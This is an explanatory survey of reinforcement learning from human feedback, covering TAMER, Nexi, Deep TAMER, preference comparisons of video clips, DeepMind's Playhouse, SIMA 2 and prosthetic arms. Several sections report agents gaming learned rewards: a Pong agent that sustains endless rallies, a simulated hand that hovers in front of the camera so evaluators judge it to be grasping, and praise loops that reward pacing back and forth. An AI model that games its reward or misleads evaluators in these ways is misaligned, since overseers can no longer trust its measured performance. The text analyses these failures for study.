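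Timing matters more with undo than with ordinary rewards. If a player dislikes Sophie picking up the eggs but gives the punishment after Sophie has turned towards the table, Sophie turns back with the eggs still in its hand. Seeing this may at least show the player which action the punishment was applied to.

### A kitchen where mistakes cost nothing

The simulation made teaching easier because every action had a predictable result, Sophie always had access to the true state of the kitchen, the player could see all of it, and the game restarted after a disaster. Guided players still needed an average of 368 actions and saw nearly 12 failed trials, which could be a serious problem for a physical robot with real eggs and an oven. Thomaz's experiment with Leonardo used a physical robot, but people taught it the names of buttons and asked it to press them, so the experiment did not test whether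 the reward findings carry over to real hardware.

Thomaz recruited the laboratory players on campus and the web players through MIT mailing lists and Craigslist. Other groups may teach differently. Tarakli's *Teachable Robots for Education* (2026) connects teachable robots with research on how children learn.

All of the changes to Sophie adapted the learner to its trainers. Cakmak and Thomaz (2014) also ask whether people can learn to teach machines better. They point out that human teaching is largely suited to human learners, and a machine may need quite different examples. For instance, a program could learn the boundary between two categories from just two examples, one on each side and as close to the boundary as possible. To choose that pair, the teacher has to know where the boundary is and understand that examples near it will help this learner more than typical ones.

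## TAMER: from Tetris to the robot Nexi

Cobot and Sophie both used ordinary reinforcement learning on people's rewards, treating them like rewards computed by a formula. W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, at the University of Texas at Austin, instead designed TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) around how they expected people to give feedback. They first tested it on the computer game Tetris (Knox and Stone, 2008, *TAMER*), and five years later Knox used it to train the robot Nexi.

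A TAMER agent learns to predict the reward its trainer would give for each action, and takes the action with the highest predicted reward. It doesn't account for what might happen afterwards, and the trainer is its only source of reward.

### From a button press to an action

To assign credit for a button press, Knox and Stone assume that feedback always concerns recent behaviour and that nobody can respond in less than 0.2 seconds. They choose a probability distribution for the trainer's delay. Each recent action then gets a share of the reward equal to the probability that the trainer was responding to it.

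For Nexi, this distribution was Uniform(−0.8 s, −0.2 s), meaning the trainer was equally likely to be responding to any moment between 0.8 and 0.2 seconds before the press. A press at 10.0 seconds therefore covers the time from 9.2 to 9.8 seconds. If the robot switched from moving forward to turning left at 9.5 seconds, each action filled half of that window, so a +1 gives each a credit of 0.5. If it switched at 9.7 seconds, moving forward gets 0.83 and turning left gets 0.17. The algorithm adds up the credit from every press, so a trainer can show stronger approval by pressing several times.

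The algorithm then fits a reward model to these credited rewards. In Tetris, the model used 22 features of the board, such as the height of each column and the number of holes (empty cells with a block somewhere above them). For each possible placement of the falling piece, it computed a weighted sum of the changes that placement would make to these features.

For example, suppose the number of holes is the only feature, its weight starts at zero and the learning rate is 0.1. The agent places a piece that creates two holes, and the trainer gives −1. The model had predicted 0, so its error is −1, and the new weight is

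0 + 0.1 × (−1) × 2 = −0.2

The model now predicts −0.2 for a placement that creates one hole and 0 for a placement that creates none, so the agent will avoid holes, even on boards it has never encountered.

Most reinforcement learning agents sometimes act at random to discover better options. Knox and Stone found that their agents usually didn't need to, because a trainer who punishes an action lowers its predicted reward until another action has a higher one. Nexi started with a random action and repeated it until the trainer responded.

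### Why TAMER ignores the future

An agent that always chooses the action with the highest predicted reward is equivalent to a reinforcement learner with a discount factor of 0, which researchers call myopic. With most reward formulas, a myopic agent would be useless. For example, a myopic chess program that earned points only for checkmate would rate every opening move the same.

A TAMER agent doesn't need to add up future rewards because Knox and Stone expect an attentive trainer to have already considered an action's later consequences. For example, a trainer who gives a −1 for covering a gap in Tetris has taken into account that the gap will be harder to fill later.

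This argument depends on trainers judging what the agent has just done. Many players of Sophie's Kitchen gave rewards for actions the agent had not yet taken, and TAMER would assign those rewards to the previous action, as Sophie's algorithm did. A myopic agent at least doesn't spread the error to the actions before that one, although its model may extend the error to similar states.

Earlier designers had also used low discount factors for human reward, without explaining why. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) reports 0.7 for Cobot and 0.75 for Sophie, whereas researchers who use programmed rewards rarely go below 0.9. Knox and Stone also found a practical reason for low values, which they call the problem of positive circuits.

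Suppose a trainer is teaching a simulated robot to walk 19 steps to a goal, where the task ends. The trainer gives +1 for each step towards the goal and nothing for a step away. With a discount factor of 0.99, walking straight to the goal is worth about 17 points. Stepping forwards and backwards forever earns +1 on every other step, which is worth about 50. An agent that plans ahead will therefore avoid the goal, while a myopic agent, which considers only the immediate reward, will walk to it.

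In their experiment on a small grid, where the shortest route also took 19 steps, 86.6% of the trainers gave rewards that created such a loop. Agents did best with low discount factors, and their performance collapsed as the factor approached 1. Trainers' preference for praise, which Thomaz and colleagues had seen in Sophie's Kitchen, can therefore seriously harm the performance of an agent that gives heavy weight to distant rewards.

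The disadvantage of myopia is that the trainer has to teach the right action everywhere. An agent that planned ahead could learn where the goal is and work out its own route, but a myopic agent has to learn to turn left at one corner and go straight at the next. Knox and Stone describe this as micromanaging the agent. Because a myopic agent learns which moves the trainer liked but not their purpose, it will keep trying its usual route after someone blocks it, until the trainer teaches it a detour.

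Knox and Stone did get longer-term learning to work by changing what happened at the goal. Reaching it now sent the agent back to the start instead of ending the task, and the rewards it earned after that still counted. In the example above, an agent that keeps walking to the goal can now earn +1 on almost every step forever, which is worth nearly 100 points and beats the loop. With this change, agents learned the task even with a discount factor of 0.99. There was also some evidence that they had learned where the goal was and could cope better when the environment changed.

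However, the grid had only 30 states, and the algorithm could recalculate the value of every state about 40 times per step. Many reinforcement learning algorithms mostly update states near the agent's current position, which is more practical in large tasks. When Knox and Stone limited their agent this way, performance fell again, apparently because of the trainers' positive bias.

### Fast learning and a low ceiling in Tetris

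Nine people trained Tetris agents. Five had a background in artificial intelligence, and four had no background in computer science. They were not told how the agent learned. Each person practised on two agents before training the one used for the results.

By their third game, these agents cleared an average of about 66 lines. The closest competitor among the learning programs Knox and Stone compared needed 120 games to reach 50 lines. Other programs eventually played far better. A genetic algorithm, which improves a population of programs by selection, had learned nothing after 500 games but cleared 586,103 lines per game after 3,000 games.

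Knox and Stone suspect that the agent stopped improving at a low level because they updated the model in steps of a constant size. The model, a weighted sum of features, may also have been too simple to represent the trainers' rewards. More feedback might not have helped, and most trainers stopped giving it by the end of the fifth game because they did not think they could improve the agent further.

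A Tetris agent placed less than one piece per second, so it was usually clear which placement a press referred to. Knox and Stone tested the delay rule on Mountain Car, where a simulated car must rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to climb one. The agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to judge single actions. Each press applied to the actions taken between 0.6 and 0.2 seconds earlier.

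Nineteen people trained agents for this task. On average, the agents reached the top faster than a conventional learning program tuned for quick results. They also beat a program tuned for performance over 20 attempts during the first five attempts, after which the two were about equal. Agents with the least successful trainers did somewhat worse than this second program.

### Five behaviours for one robot

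Nexi was the first physical robot to learn with TAMER. Its task involved a marker that the trainer could pick up and move. A motion-capture system with infrared cameras tracked both the marker and the robot, and sensors in the wheels helped track the robot.

Knox and colleagues wanted to find out whether one algorithm could learn different behaviours if the trainer changed only the feedback and the marker's position. Knox trained all five behaviours himself.

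| Behaviour | What Nexi should do | Active training (minutes) | Whole session (minutes) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Go to | Approach the marker and stop just in front of it | 27.3 | 38.5 |
| Keep conversational distance | Approach the marker and stop about 60 cm away | 9.5 | 11.4 |
| Look away | Turn until it faces away from the marker | 5.9 | 7.9 |
| Toy tantrum | Stay still if the marker is close in front, otherwise turn from side to side | 4.7 | 6.9 |
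| Magnetic control | Move away when the marker is behind it, as if repelled | 7.3 | 16.4 |

The whole session includes time when Knox had switched learning off with a button on the remote. Nexi then continued to show what it had learned.

Nexi's model predicted the reward for an action by averaging the rewards recorded in the most similar situations where Nexi had tried that action. The number of situations was the square root of the number of examples, rounded down, so with nine examples it averaged three. If two of them had a reward of +1 and the third had a mistaken −1, the prediction would still be positive, at about 0.33. The model also moved predictions towards zero when the recorded situations were less similar to the current one, so that one or two early punishments wouldn't put Nexi off an action altogether.

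The later behaviours took much less time to train than the first, but by then Knox had half a day more practice, had found what he considered a better training strategy, and had added an alarm to the system. Differences between the behaviours are unlikely to explain all of the drop in training time, because "go to" took almost three times as long as "keep conversational distance", and the two differ only in where the robot stops. The study can't separate the effects of practice, strategy and the alarm.

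The study is good evidence that the same algorithm can learn several behaviours on a real robot. It is only weak evidence that untrained people could teach them, because Knox, who trained Nexi himself, had invented the algorithm, knew which presses it would misinterpret and decided when a behaviour was good enough.

The table also leaves out failed sessions. Knox's web page *Videos of Nexi being trained with TAMER* lists the recordings in order. After "go to" succeeded, magnetic control failed three times and succeeded only after Knox had taught two other behaviours.

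### When the robot and the trainer disagreed about what was happening

Nearly all the failures happened because the trainer was judging one situation or action and the algorithm recorded the feedback for another. One cause was that Nexi needed a moment to accelerate whenever it changed its movement, so the new action began in the software before the trainer could see it.

Suppose the software switches from moving forward to turning at 9.5 seconds, but Nexi visibly rolls forward until 10.0. The trainer dislikes the forward movement and presses −1 at 10.2 seconds. The window for that feedback runs from 9.4 to 10.0 seconds, and the software recorded a turn for the last 0.5 seconds of it. Turning therefore receives five-sixths of the negative feedback, even though the trainer saw Nexi rolling forward.

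Knox and colleagues responded by making each action last longer, with 2.5 seconds for a turn and 1.5 seconds for moving forward or staying still. This gave the trainer time to see and respond to each action, and made a press less likely to cover two steps. If presses come at random moments, a 0.6-second window covers two steps 40% of the time with 1.5-second steps and 24% of the time with 2.5-second steps. Nexi also repeated its previous action when several actions had the same predicted reward, so it changed movement less often early in training.

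The most common cause of failure was losing track of the marker. When the trainer moved it out of the cameras' range, the software kept using its last known position. Suppose the marker was last recorded in front of Nexi, but the trainer has since carried it behind the robot. In magnetic control, Nexi should now move forward, but it stays still because the software still places the marker in front. The trainer punishes Nexi for staying still, so the model learns that staying still is wrong when the marker is in front, which is the opposite of what the trainer wants.

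Knox added an alarm that sounded whenever the system lost the marker, so the trainer knew to bring the marker back or stop giving feedback. He then taught the remaining four behaviours in consecutive sessions. The remote also had a stop button, which switched off learning and made Nexi stand still so that it wouldn't hit anything.

Such problems rarely arise in simulations like Sophie's Kitchen. Knox and colleagues compare them with a finding by Crick and colleagues. People who steered a robot using only what its sensors detected did the task worse than people who watched a video feed, but the robot learned more from the sensor-only group's demonstrations.

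An alarm reveals only one kind of error. In *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, Li, Hung and colleagues studied interfaces that show the trainer an agent's uncertainty or past performance. Knox and colleagues also planned to have Nexi signal its next action with its face, so that the trainer could punish a harmful action before it happened. This would give trainers a proper way to give feedback on future actions, which Sophie's players had tried to do with ordinary rewards.

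### Deep TAMER: learning from the screen

Nexi's model described each situation with only two numbers, and the Tetris model used 22. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to raw images from the Atari game *Bowling*. The state was the two most recent screens, or 51,200 numbers, and the reward model was a deep neural network.

A person can't give enough feedback in a few minutes to train a large network from nothing. Warnell and colleagues therefore trained the part that processes images in advance, without any feedback. It learned to compress screens from random play into 100 numbers that preserved enough detail to reconstruct the image. The trainer's feedback was then needed only to train a small network that used these numbers. The algorithm also stored all the feedback and did an extra round of learning from it every 10 steps, while trainers gave feedback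 about once every 25 steps.

Deep TAMER's delay window was much longer than Nexi's, running from 4 to 0.2 seconds before the press. At about 20 steps per second, one press covered about 76 steps. If two actions each filled half of the window, Nexi's algorithm would split a +1 into two rewards of 0.5, while Deep TAMER would record +1 for both and give each example half as much weight in training.

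Nine people trained agents with Deep TAMER. Each played two games, practised training for 10 minutes, and then trained a new agent for 15 minutes. The agents' average score passed their trainers' after 7 minutes and a professional game tester's after 15. Six of the nine trainers produced an agent that played better than they did, and the other three produced one that played equally well.

Five other people used the original TAMER with the same images, and their agents learned nothing useful. Double DQN and A3C, two deep reinforcement learning algorithms that learn from the game's score, also failed when given the same 15 minutes. Warnell and colleagues report that such algorithms scored only 35 to 70 out of 270 after days of training.

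*Bowling* especially suits a human trainer. The score changes only after the ball reaches the pins, so an algorithm that relies on the score gets little information, but a person can see within seconds that the bowler is standing in the wrong place. Deep TAMER's advantage could be much smaller in a game with frequent points. The 15 minutes also exclude the earlier training on images, and two games are a rough measure of how well each trainer could play.

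### What later researchers kept and changed

Researchers still use TAMER as a reference method. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025) uses it in a study of whether a robot's appearance affects how much praise people give. Researchers also still use its delay window. *Feedback Manipulation Regularization* (2026) tried windows of 300, 600 and 1,000 milliseconds on one task and got average success rates of 69%, 71% and 76%. Results varied so much between runs that these differences may be due to chance.

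Others dropped the rule that all reward must come from the trainer. The survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes DQN-TAMER, which trains one agent on human feedback and another on the task's reward, then acts on a weighted average of their policies. This could help with the low limit on performance in Tetris, since the agent can keep improving after the trainer has no more useful feedback to give.

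A more basic objection is that TAMER assumes a trainer's reward depends only on the state and the action. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), later work showed that it also depends on the agent's current policy. A trainer might praise Nexi for stopping at 90 cm on its first attempt, but punish the same stop once it usually manages 60 cm. The COACH algorithm of 2017 therefore treats feedback as an advantage, a measure of how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour. Knox and Stone had expected trainers to raise their standards, and recommended models that give more weight to recent feedback. This helps a TAMER agent adapt, but its model still has to unlearn the earlier praise.

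*GUIDE* (2024) kept the live trainer but replaced separate button presses with a continuous rating. It also trained a second model to imitate the trainer, so that learning could continue after the person left. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) found that, with this approach, people's standards change during a session and the results depend heavily on who the trainer is. It converted the ratings into preferences between moments close together in time, when the trainer's standards are likely to have been the same.

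Short-sighted learning has also reappeared in work on preferences. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) points out that some algorithms learn a reward model for a multi-step task and then use it with a discount factor of 0, which would be a mistake if the model predicted ordinary rewards. The paper argues that people's preferences may instead reflect how far each action falls short of the best one available. A model of those preferences already takes the future into account, so an agent can choose the action with the highest score, as TAMER does.

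## Judging video clips: Atari games, simulated robots and a virtual playroom

A TAMER trainer watches the agent the whole time it learns, which is practical when learning takes minutes. Christiano and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI and DeepMind, wanted to train agents that practise for far longer than anyone could watch. In their 2017 study, people compared pairs of short video clips showing less than 1% of what the agent did.

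The agents learned seven Atari games and eight tasks with simulated robots, such as hopping forward on one leg. Each already had a game score or a reward formula, which the researchers used to measure the results but hid from the agents. They blacked out the score on the Atari screen. They also let a run continue after a robot fell over, because ending it would have revealed part of the goal.

### From clips to behaviour

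While the agent practises with its current reward model, a person compares pairs of short clips from the agent's recent behaviour. For each pair, the person picks the better clip, calls a tie or answers "can't tell". A program keeps refitting the reward model to these choices with the Bradley-Terry formula, counting a tie as half a choice for each clip and dropping the "can't tell" answers.

For example, someone teaching a backflip might first see two clips of random twitching and choose the one in which the robot leans back slightly. The reward model then predicts more reward for leaning back, so the agent does it more often. Later pairs might show a half-turn next to a fall, and eventually a clean landing next to a clumsy one.

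The program also has to choose which pairs of clips to show a person. The researchers fitted three neural networks to different random samples of the choices and used the average of their predictions as the reward. The program drew ten times as many pairs as it needed and kept those on which the three networks' predictions differed most. If all three predict an 80% chance that the person will prefer clip A, the answer will probably change little, but if they predict 10%, 50% and 90%, it will correct at least one of them. This is only a rough measure of how useful a question is, and on some tasks it worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

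### How people's choices compared with perfect ones

Contractors did most of the judging. They received a short description of each task, and for Atari games they were told to play for five minutes first. They averaged three to five seconds per pair of clips, for a total of 30 minutes to 5 hours per task.

To see how much human error mattered, Christiano and colleagues also trained agents on synthetic labels from a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward.

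| Task | Human comparisons | Who judged | Result |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 each | Contractors, with a researcher for two tasks | Between half as efficient as synthetic labels and equally efficient, but better on one task |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Contractors | Similar to synthetic labels or slightly worse on most games |
| Backflip | 900 | Researchers | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
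| Moving forward on one leg | 800 | Researchers | Learned |
| Keeping level with other cars | 1,300 | Researchers | Stayed level for much of the time |

"Half as efficient" means an agent needed twice as many human comparisons as synthetic ones to do equally well. Each result for human labels comes from a single run, while the synthetic results are averages of three or five runs, so small differences between the two could be due to chance.

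People did better than the program at training a four-legged robot called Ant. They were told to prefer clips in which it stood upright, which turned out to help it learn to move. They also did better on *Enduro*, a racing game in which the player has to overtake other cars. An agent that drives at random hardly ever overtakes anyone, so the score gives it little to learn from. If the score doesn't change in either clip, the program records a tie, but a person can see that the car in one clip is catching up with the traffic and choose that clip.

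On *Qbert*, where the player changes the colour of blocks by jumping on them, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level. Christiano and colleagues suspect that short clips of this game are confusing. The contractors also had to ignore how the agent got into a situation and judge only what they saw in the clip, so they couldn't give the agent credit for a plan that took longer than two seconds.

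Simulated robots trained with 1,400 synthetic labels did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. One explanation is that the reward model also rewards behaviour that usually leads to success, so the agent gets hints earlier. In the published version of the study, Christiano and colleagues add that they could not rule out more ordinary causes, such as a change in the scale of the rewards.

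The robot results are a weaker test of human judgement because the contractors had specific instructions for comparing clips. For the hopping robot, they were to judge movement to the right first and use height to break ties. These instructions are close to a reward formula in words, so the experiments mainly test whether people can apply a rule consistently to hundreds of clips.

The backflip is a better test of teaching a goal that is easier to judge than to write. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), teaching it took less than an hour of a person's time, while the robot gained about 70 hours of simulated experience. The 900 pairs of clips, at a second and a half per clip, add up to 45 minutes of footage. OpenAI's researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula for a backflip, which worked, but they considered the resulting backflip much less elegant.

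It is less clear that an outsider could have taught the backflip. DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback* lists backflips among the behaviours a non-expert could teach, sometimes in as little as 30 minutes. But Christiano and colleagues state in the study that they gave the feedback for all three new behaviours themselves.

Human judgement was cheap in these quantities. The researchers estimated that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and that a day of computing for one Atari agent would cost about $25.

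### Endless rallies in Pong

In the normal procedure, people compared clips throughout training, though less and less often. Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the comparisons at the beginning, so that the agent then kept learning from a reward model that no longer changed.

In *Pong*, a simple table tennis game, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score. It kept up extremely long rallies, repeating the same sequence of shots. The comparisons in this experiment were synthetic, so human error can't explain the result.

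The early clips are the likely cause. Early in training, the agent misses most balls and rarely wins a point, so the reward model gets many examples of losing and few of scoring. Suppose it learns a reward of −1 for losing a point and 0 for everything else. Winning a point then earns nothing and starts another rally that the agent might lose, so the agent can do no better than a rally that never ends.

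The model could have this fault and still predict nearly all of the early choices correctly, because the fault concerns play that the agent had not yet reached. Testing the model on more clips of beginners wouldn't reveal the fault either, but comparisons of the agent's current play can, since one of them will eventually pair a rally with a winning shot. For the same reason, the Atari reward models learned only from the latest 3,000 comparisons, which gave more weight to recent behaviour.

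Continuing to ask people to compare clips helps only if the problem is visible in a clip. Two seconds of an endless rally look like good defence, so a person who compares them with a lost point will rightly choose the rally. They would have to watch for longer to notice the repetition.

### A hand in front of the camera

OpenAI's account also describes a failure that the study leaves out. A simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object instead moved between the camera and the object. It only appeared to be holding the object, but the people judging the clips approved.

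OpenAI describes such policies as tricking the evaluators, but an agent can learn one without any notion of a camera or a person. On a flat screen, a hand around an object and a hand in front of it can look almost the same. If trainers prefer both to a hand that is clearly in the wrong place, the reward model learns to reward both highly. Hovering in front of the object is probably much easier than closing the fingers around it, so trial and error will tend to find hovering first.

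More comparisons from the same camera wouldn't have solved this. New clips of *Pong* would have given new information to a trainer who could recognise a winning shot, but each new clip of the robot hand would have hidden the same fact. Each mistaken choice would then have made the reward model more confident. Hiring more trainers would have had the same effect, because they would all have made the same mistake.

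OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. It reports that this addressed the problem but gives no success rates. Like Knox's alarm for the robot Nexi, the lines gave the trainer more information without changing the learning algorithm. In Nexi's case, the tracking system had lost a marker that the trainer could still see, whereas in OpenAI's the trainer couldn't see the gap between the hand and the object.

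The white lines worked because someone had noticed the false grasp and knew what was missing from the picture. A designer could also show the scene from a second angle, or test whether the object rises when the hand does. That test doesn't depend on how the scene looks, but someone has to write one for each task, and avoiding that work was one reason to use human judges.

### Marking progress in a virtual playroom

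When people choose between clips, an agent learns which of its attempts was better, but it first has to make a reasonable attempt. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) therefore used recordings of people playing to train agents from the start, and collected comparisons during training.

DeepMind followed the same order in the Playhouse, a simulated 3D house with randomly arranged rooms, furniture and toys. Two players interact there for five minutes. One gives instructions or asks questions, such as "Build a tower with books in living area", and the other carries them out or answers. DeepMind (2021) first trained an agent to play the second role, mainly by having it imitate people. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the Interactive Agents Team (2022) then used people's judgements to improve the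 agent.

Writing a reward formula for such requests would be hard. DeepMind's *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022) gives the example of putting a ball "close to" a box. A ball inside the box is technically as close as possible, but the speaker probably wants it next to the box.

Comparing two clips didn't suit the playroom either. A person might ask for a tower of books in one recording and ask what colour the sofa is in another, so there is no sensible way to choose between the two. The team instead asked people to watch one recording and mark the moments when the agent made progress or went wrong. If the instruction was to put an orange duck on a shelf in the bedroom, picking up the duck or entering the bedroom got a positive mark. Picking up something else or knocking over other objects got a negative one.

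The team turned these marks into preferences between two moments in the same recording. If the only marks between minute one and minute two are positive, the person prefers the situation at minute two. If they are all negative, the person prefers minute one. The algorithm skips pairs of moments with mixed marks between them. It uses the Bradley-Terry formula to fit a score U for everything that has happened up to each moment, and the agent's reward is the change in that score:

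reward at step t = U(t + 1) − U(t)

Suppose the instruction is to put a tissue roll in the bath. U might rise from 0 to 1 when the agent picks up the roll, and from 1 to 2 when it puts the roll in the bath. If the agent drops the roll on the way, U falls back to 0 and the reward is −1. An agent that picks up the roll and drops it again gains nothing overall, apart from discounting. This reduces the problem of positive circuits that Knox and Stone found, where an agent could collect praise forever by stepping back and forth. It works only if the people marking the recordings notice the drops as well as the pick-ups.

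The people judging the playroom recordings watched from the agent's point of view, read the dialogue and could move back and forth through the video. This gave them more context than a two-second clip of *Qbert* would, and let them check what the agent could see when it made a choice, but they couldn't see what happened behind it.

The team collected 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 five-minute recordings, about 14 marks each. The recordings total about 30,000 hours of play. Some showed two people playing together. In others, a second person watched the agent and took over when it failed, so the recording contained both the mistake and a correction. Most recordings were marked by only one person, which leaves individual habits and errors largely unchecked.

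The agent then practised on replayed sessions. The program set up the same rooms, repeated what the original person had said and done, and let the agent respond freely. The agent could make millions of attempts without a live partner, but the recorded person couldn't react to it. If the agent asked "The white or the red one?", the recording might continue without an answer.

### What the marks added to imitation

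In live sessions with people, the agent trained on the marks succeeded 89% of the time. The Interactive Agents Team puts this at 92% or 93% of the success rate of people in the same role, which implies that people succeeded about 96% of the time. The agent trained only by imitation did significantly worse and took longer, but the team shows that agent's success rate only on a chart.

An automatic test, in which the agent had to put one object next to another, gives a clearer comparison. The imitation agent eventually stopped improving, even with further imitation training. Reinforcement learning from the marks then roughly doubled its success rate. The agent trained this way also did better than an imitation agent more than twice its size in 162 difficult situations taken from real sessions.

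The most useful comparison was with agents trained with programmed rewards on six simple tasks, such as counting or lifting objects. These agents did well on those tasks but poorly on people's own requests. They could learn from a programmed reward to put one named object next to another, but apparently not to handle the many ways people phrase such a request.

These results are good evidence that the agent learned something from the marks that it could not have learned from more training on the same demonstrations. The team didn't compare marking with collecting an equal amount of new demonstrations, so the results don't show that marking was the best use of so much human effort. Marking helped the agent more with moving objects than with answering questions.

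The Interactive Agents Team saw the same need for fresh judgements as in *Pong*. It tested repeated rounds of marking and training on one task, building towers. The team collected and marked 55,000 sessions with the imitation agent, trained a better agent, and then repeated the process with 66,000 sessions of the new one. Each round improved the results, and after the second the agent scored higher than people did on this task. The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of judging newer behaviour from that of having twice as much data.

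How people mark progress remains a weakness, because they tend to judge each moment by itself and the algorithm gives every mark equal weight. For example, an agent may have to take three toys out of a box to reach the one somebody asked for. If people usually mark removing the other toys as an error, the agent may avoid doing it and never reach the right one.

### A language model as the judge

People judged nearly everything in the playroom. The team tried once to replace the person who gave the instructions, by training a second agent to imitate them. Agents that practised with this second agent did as well in live sessions as those that practised on recordings, but worse in the difficult situations.

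SIMA 2, a later agent from Google DeepMind, relies much more on models. It uses a version of the company's Gemini model to play commercial 3D games, with only the screen as input and a keyboard and mouse as controls. The SIMA Team trained it mostly on recordings of people playing, and then with reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result (*SIMA 2*, 2025).

Programs also do much of the testing, for example by looking for a message on the screen. Such a program can count an accident as a success, so for some tasks the team made it wait until the message had been visible for several seconds. When no program can check a task, people watch the video. They don't always agree, so the team collects five independent ratings for each one.

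When SIMA 2 learns an unfamiliar game, Gemini models take over setting tasks and scoring attempts. One model gives SIMA 2 tasks that it can probably achieve, and another scores a video of each attempt from 0 to 100. The score depends on whether the agent completed the task and avoided unnecessary actions, and 50 or more counts as success. SIMA 2 then trains on its own scored attempts. The team had earlier adjusted the scoring model's written instructions until its scores matched human preferences on a small set of recordings.

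The team tested this in *ASKA*, a Viking survival game that SIMA 2 had not trained on. The agent at first succeeded at fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks, such as gathering berries or putting out a campfire. After several rounds, it scored above 50 on every task, and its average score was higher than that of people who had played the game for hours.

The Gemini-based judge that supplied the training scores also produced these results. If it overrates some kind of behaviour, the agent will learn that behaviour and its measured performance will rise. The SIMA Team doesn't report how often the judge agrees with people, either on the recordings used to adjust it or on the videos of the improved agent. Agreement on the early recordings wouldn't show that the judge scores the later videos accurately, because the agent's behaviour changes as it learns, as it did in *Pong*.

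The judge also has no access to the game's internal state, so it could make the same kind of mistake as the people who watched the robot hand. Its mistakes might have wider effects than theirs, because the model that sets the tasks uses the scores to find skills that need more practice. If the judge wrongly scores a skill as learned, the agent may get fewer chances to practise it.

There is some evidence that the agent's progress was real. When people instructed the original and improved agents to work through *ASKA*'s sequence of tools and buildings, the improved agent got much further and built a shelter within an hour. This result comes from the game itself, so it doesn't depend on Gemini's scores. But the agent could have got that far even if Gemini had scored many individual attempts wrongly. Human ratings of the videos Gemini scored would show how often it was wrong, and the team already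 collects such ratings for its other tests.

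## Prosthetic arms: when the user is both controller and trainer

The people who compared video clips or marked playroom recordings could give the task their full attention, but someone who trains a prosthetic arm while wearing it also has to steer it with the few muscle signals they have left.

### More joints than muscle signals

Muscles produce small electrical signals when they contract. A myoelectric prosthesis picks these up, usually through electrodes on the skin, and a controller turns them into commands for the arm's motors.

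*Fine-tuning Myoelectric Control through Reinforcement Learning in a Game Environment* (Freitag, Zbinden and colleagues, 2024) describes two common types of controller. Direct control links a muscle to a joint, which moves when the muscle's signal passes a threshold. This often leaves the user with two opposing muscle groups, such as the biceps and triceps. They might use these to bend and straighten the elbow, then switch modes to turn the wrist. Pattern recognition instead uses a trained program to infer the intended movement from all the signals together. The user must first record many repetitions of every movement, and their muscles may behave differently in daily life than during recording.

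The most advanced arms have far more functions than this. *Teaching a Powered Prosthetic Arm with an Intact Arm Using Reinforcement Learning* (Vasan, 2017) reports that the Modular Prosthetic Limb can make 26 independent movements, and that a user could in principle control 17 functions separately. One solution is for the arm to control some of the joints itself and learn how to move them from its user's approval or disapproval. The user wouldn't need to understand the controller or visit a clinic to change it.

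### An actor and a critic

In 2011, Pilarski, Dawson and colleagues tried this on a simulated robot arm with a moving elbow and wrist (*Online Human Training of a Myoelectric Prosthesis Controller via Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*). The state was four numbers: the angles of the two joints, the difference between biceps and triceps activity, and the same difference for the muscles that bend and straighten the wrist. The learner chose a speed for each joint every 5 milliseconds.

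An actor-critic learner has two parts. The actor is the policy. Here, it computed an average speed and a spread for each joint in the current state, and drew the actual speed at random around that average. The critic predicts the total discounted reward that will follow from a state s, written V(s). After each step, the algorithm computes how far the result differed from the critic's prediction:

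δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The symbols r, s′ and γ mean the same as in Sophie's Q-learning formula. Suppose V(s) = 0.4, V(s′) = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. If the trainer approves (r = 1), then

δ = 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.4 = 1.05

If the trainer sends nothing (r = 0), then

δ = 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.05

Both parts learn from δ. With a learning rate of 0.1, approval raises V(s) from 0.4 to 0.505, while silence raises it to 0.405. The actor moves its average towards the speed it just tried when δ is positive, and away from that speed when δ is negative. If the average elbow speed is 10 units and the actor tries 14, approval moves the average to 10.42 and silence moves it to 10.02.

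Silence can also count against a behaviour, unlike in basic TAMER. Suppose a trainer has approved of a posture so often that the critic predicts 5 both before and after the next step. If the trainer now sends nothing, δ is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5, and the actor moves away from the speed it just used. Pilarski and colleagues expect the actor to explore more when rewards change like this, which could help an arm adapt to a user whose needs have changed. They also warn that prolonged inconsistency could spoil a good policy. A satisfied user could also spoil it by no longer pressing the button, as some of Cobot's users may have done.

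### Less than ten minutes of feedback

The muscle signals came from one able-bodied person, who reached out, relaxed or pulled back an arm at ten-second intervals. The learner had to move the simulated arm into the matching posture. The researchers made two recordings of about five minutes on different days and used one for training and the other for testing.

A human trainer, whom the study doesn't identify, watched the simulated arm on a screen with the target posture drawn over it. The trainer could press a key to give feedback of +0.5 or −0.5, and pressing nothing counted as zero. The elbow and wrist were trained separately before they moved together. Training took 300,000 steps and less than ten minutes of the trainer's time.

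For comparison, another learner used a hand-written reward of +1 when both joints were within 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) of their targets and −0.5 otherwise. Both learners kept the arm near its targets for most of the test recording. Pilarski and colleagues compare them only in graphs, without average errors, and the learner with the hand-written reward practised for 750,000 steps. The results show that a person's occasional feedback can be enough for this task, but they don't establish which reward works better. The human-trained arm sometimes settled slightly to one side of its target, mainly because the trainer had to judge its performance by eye.

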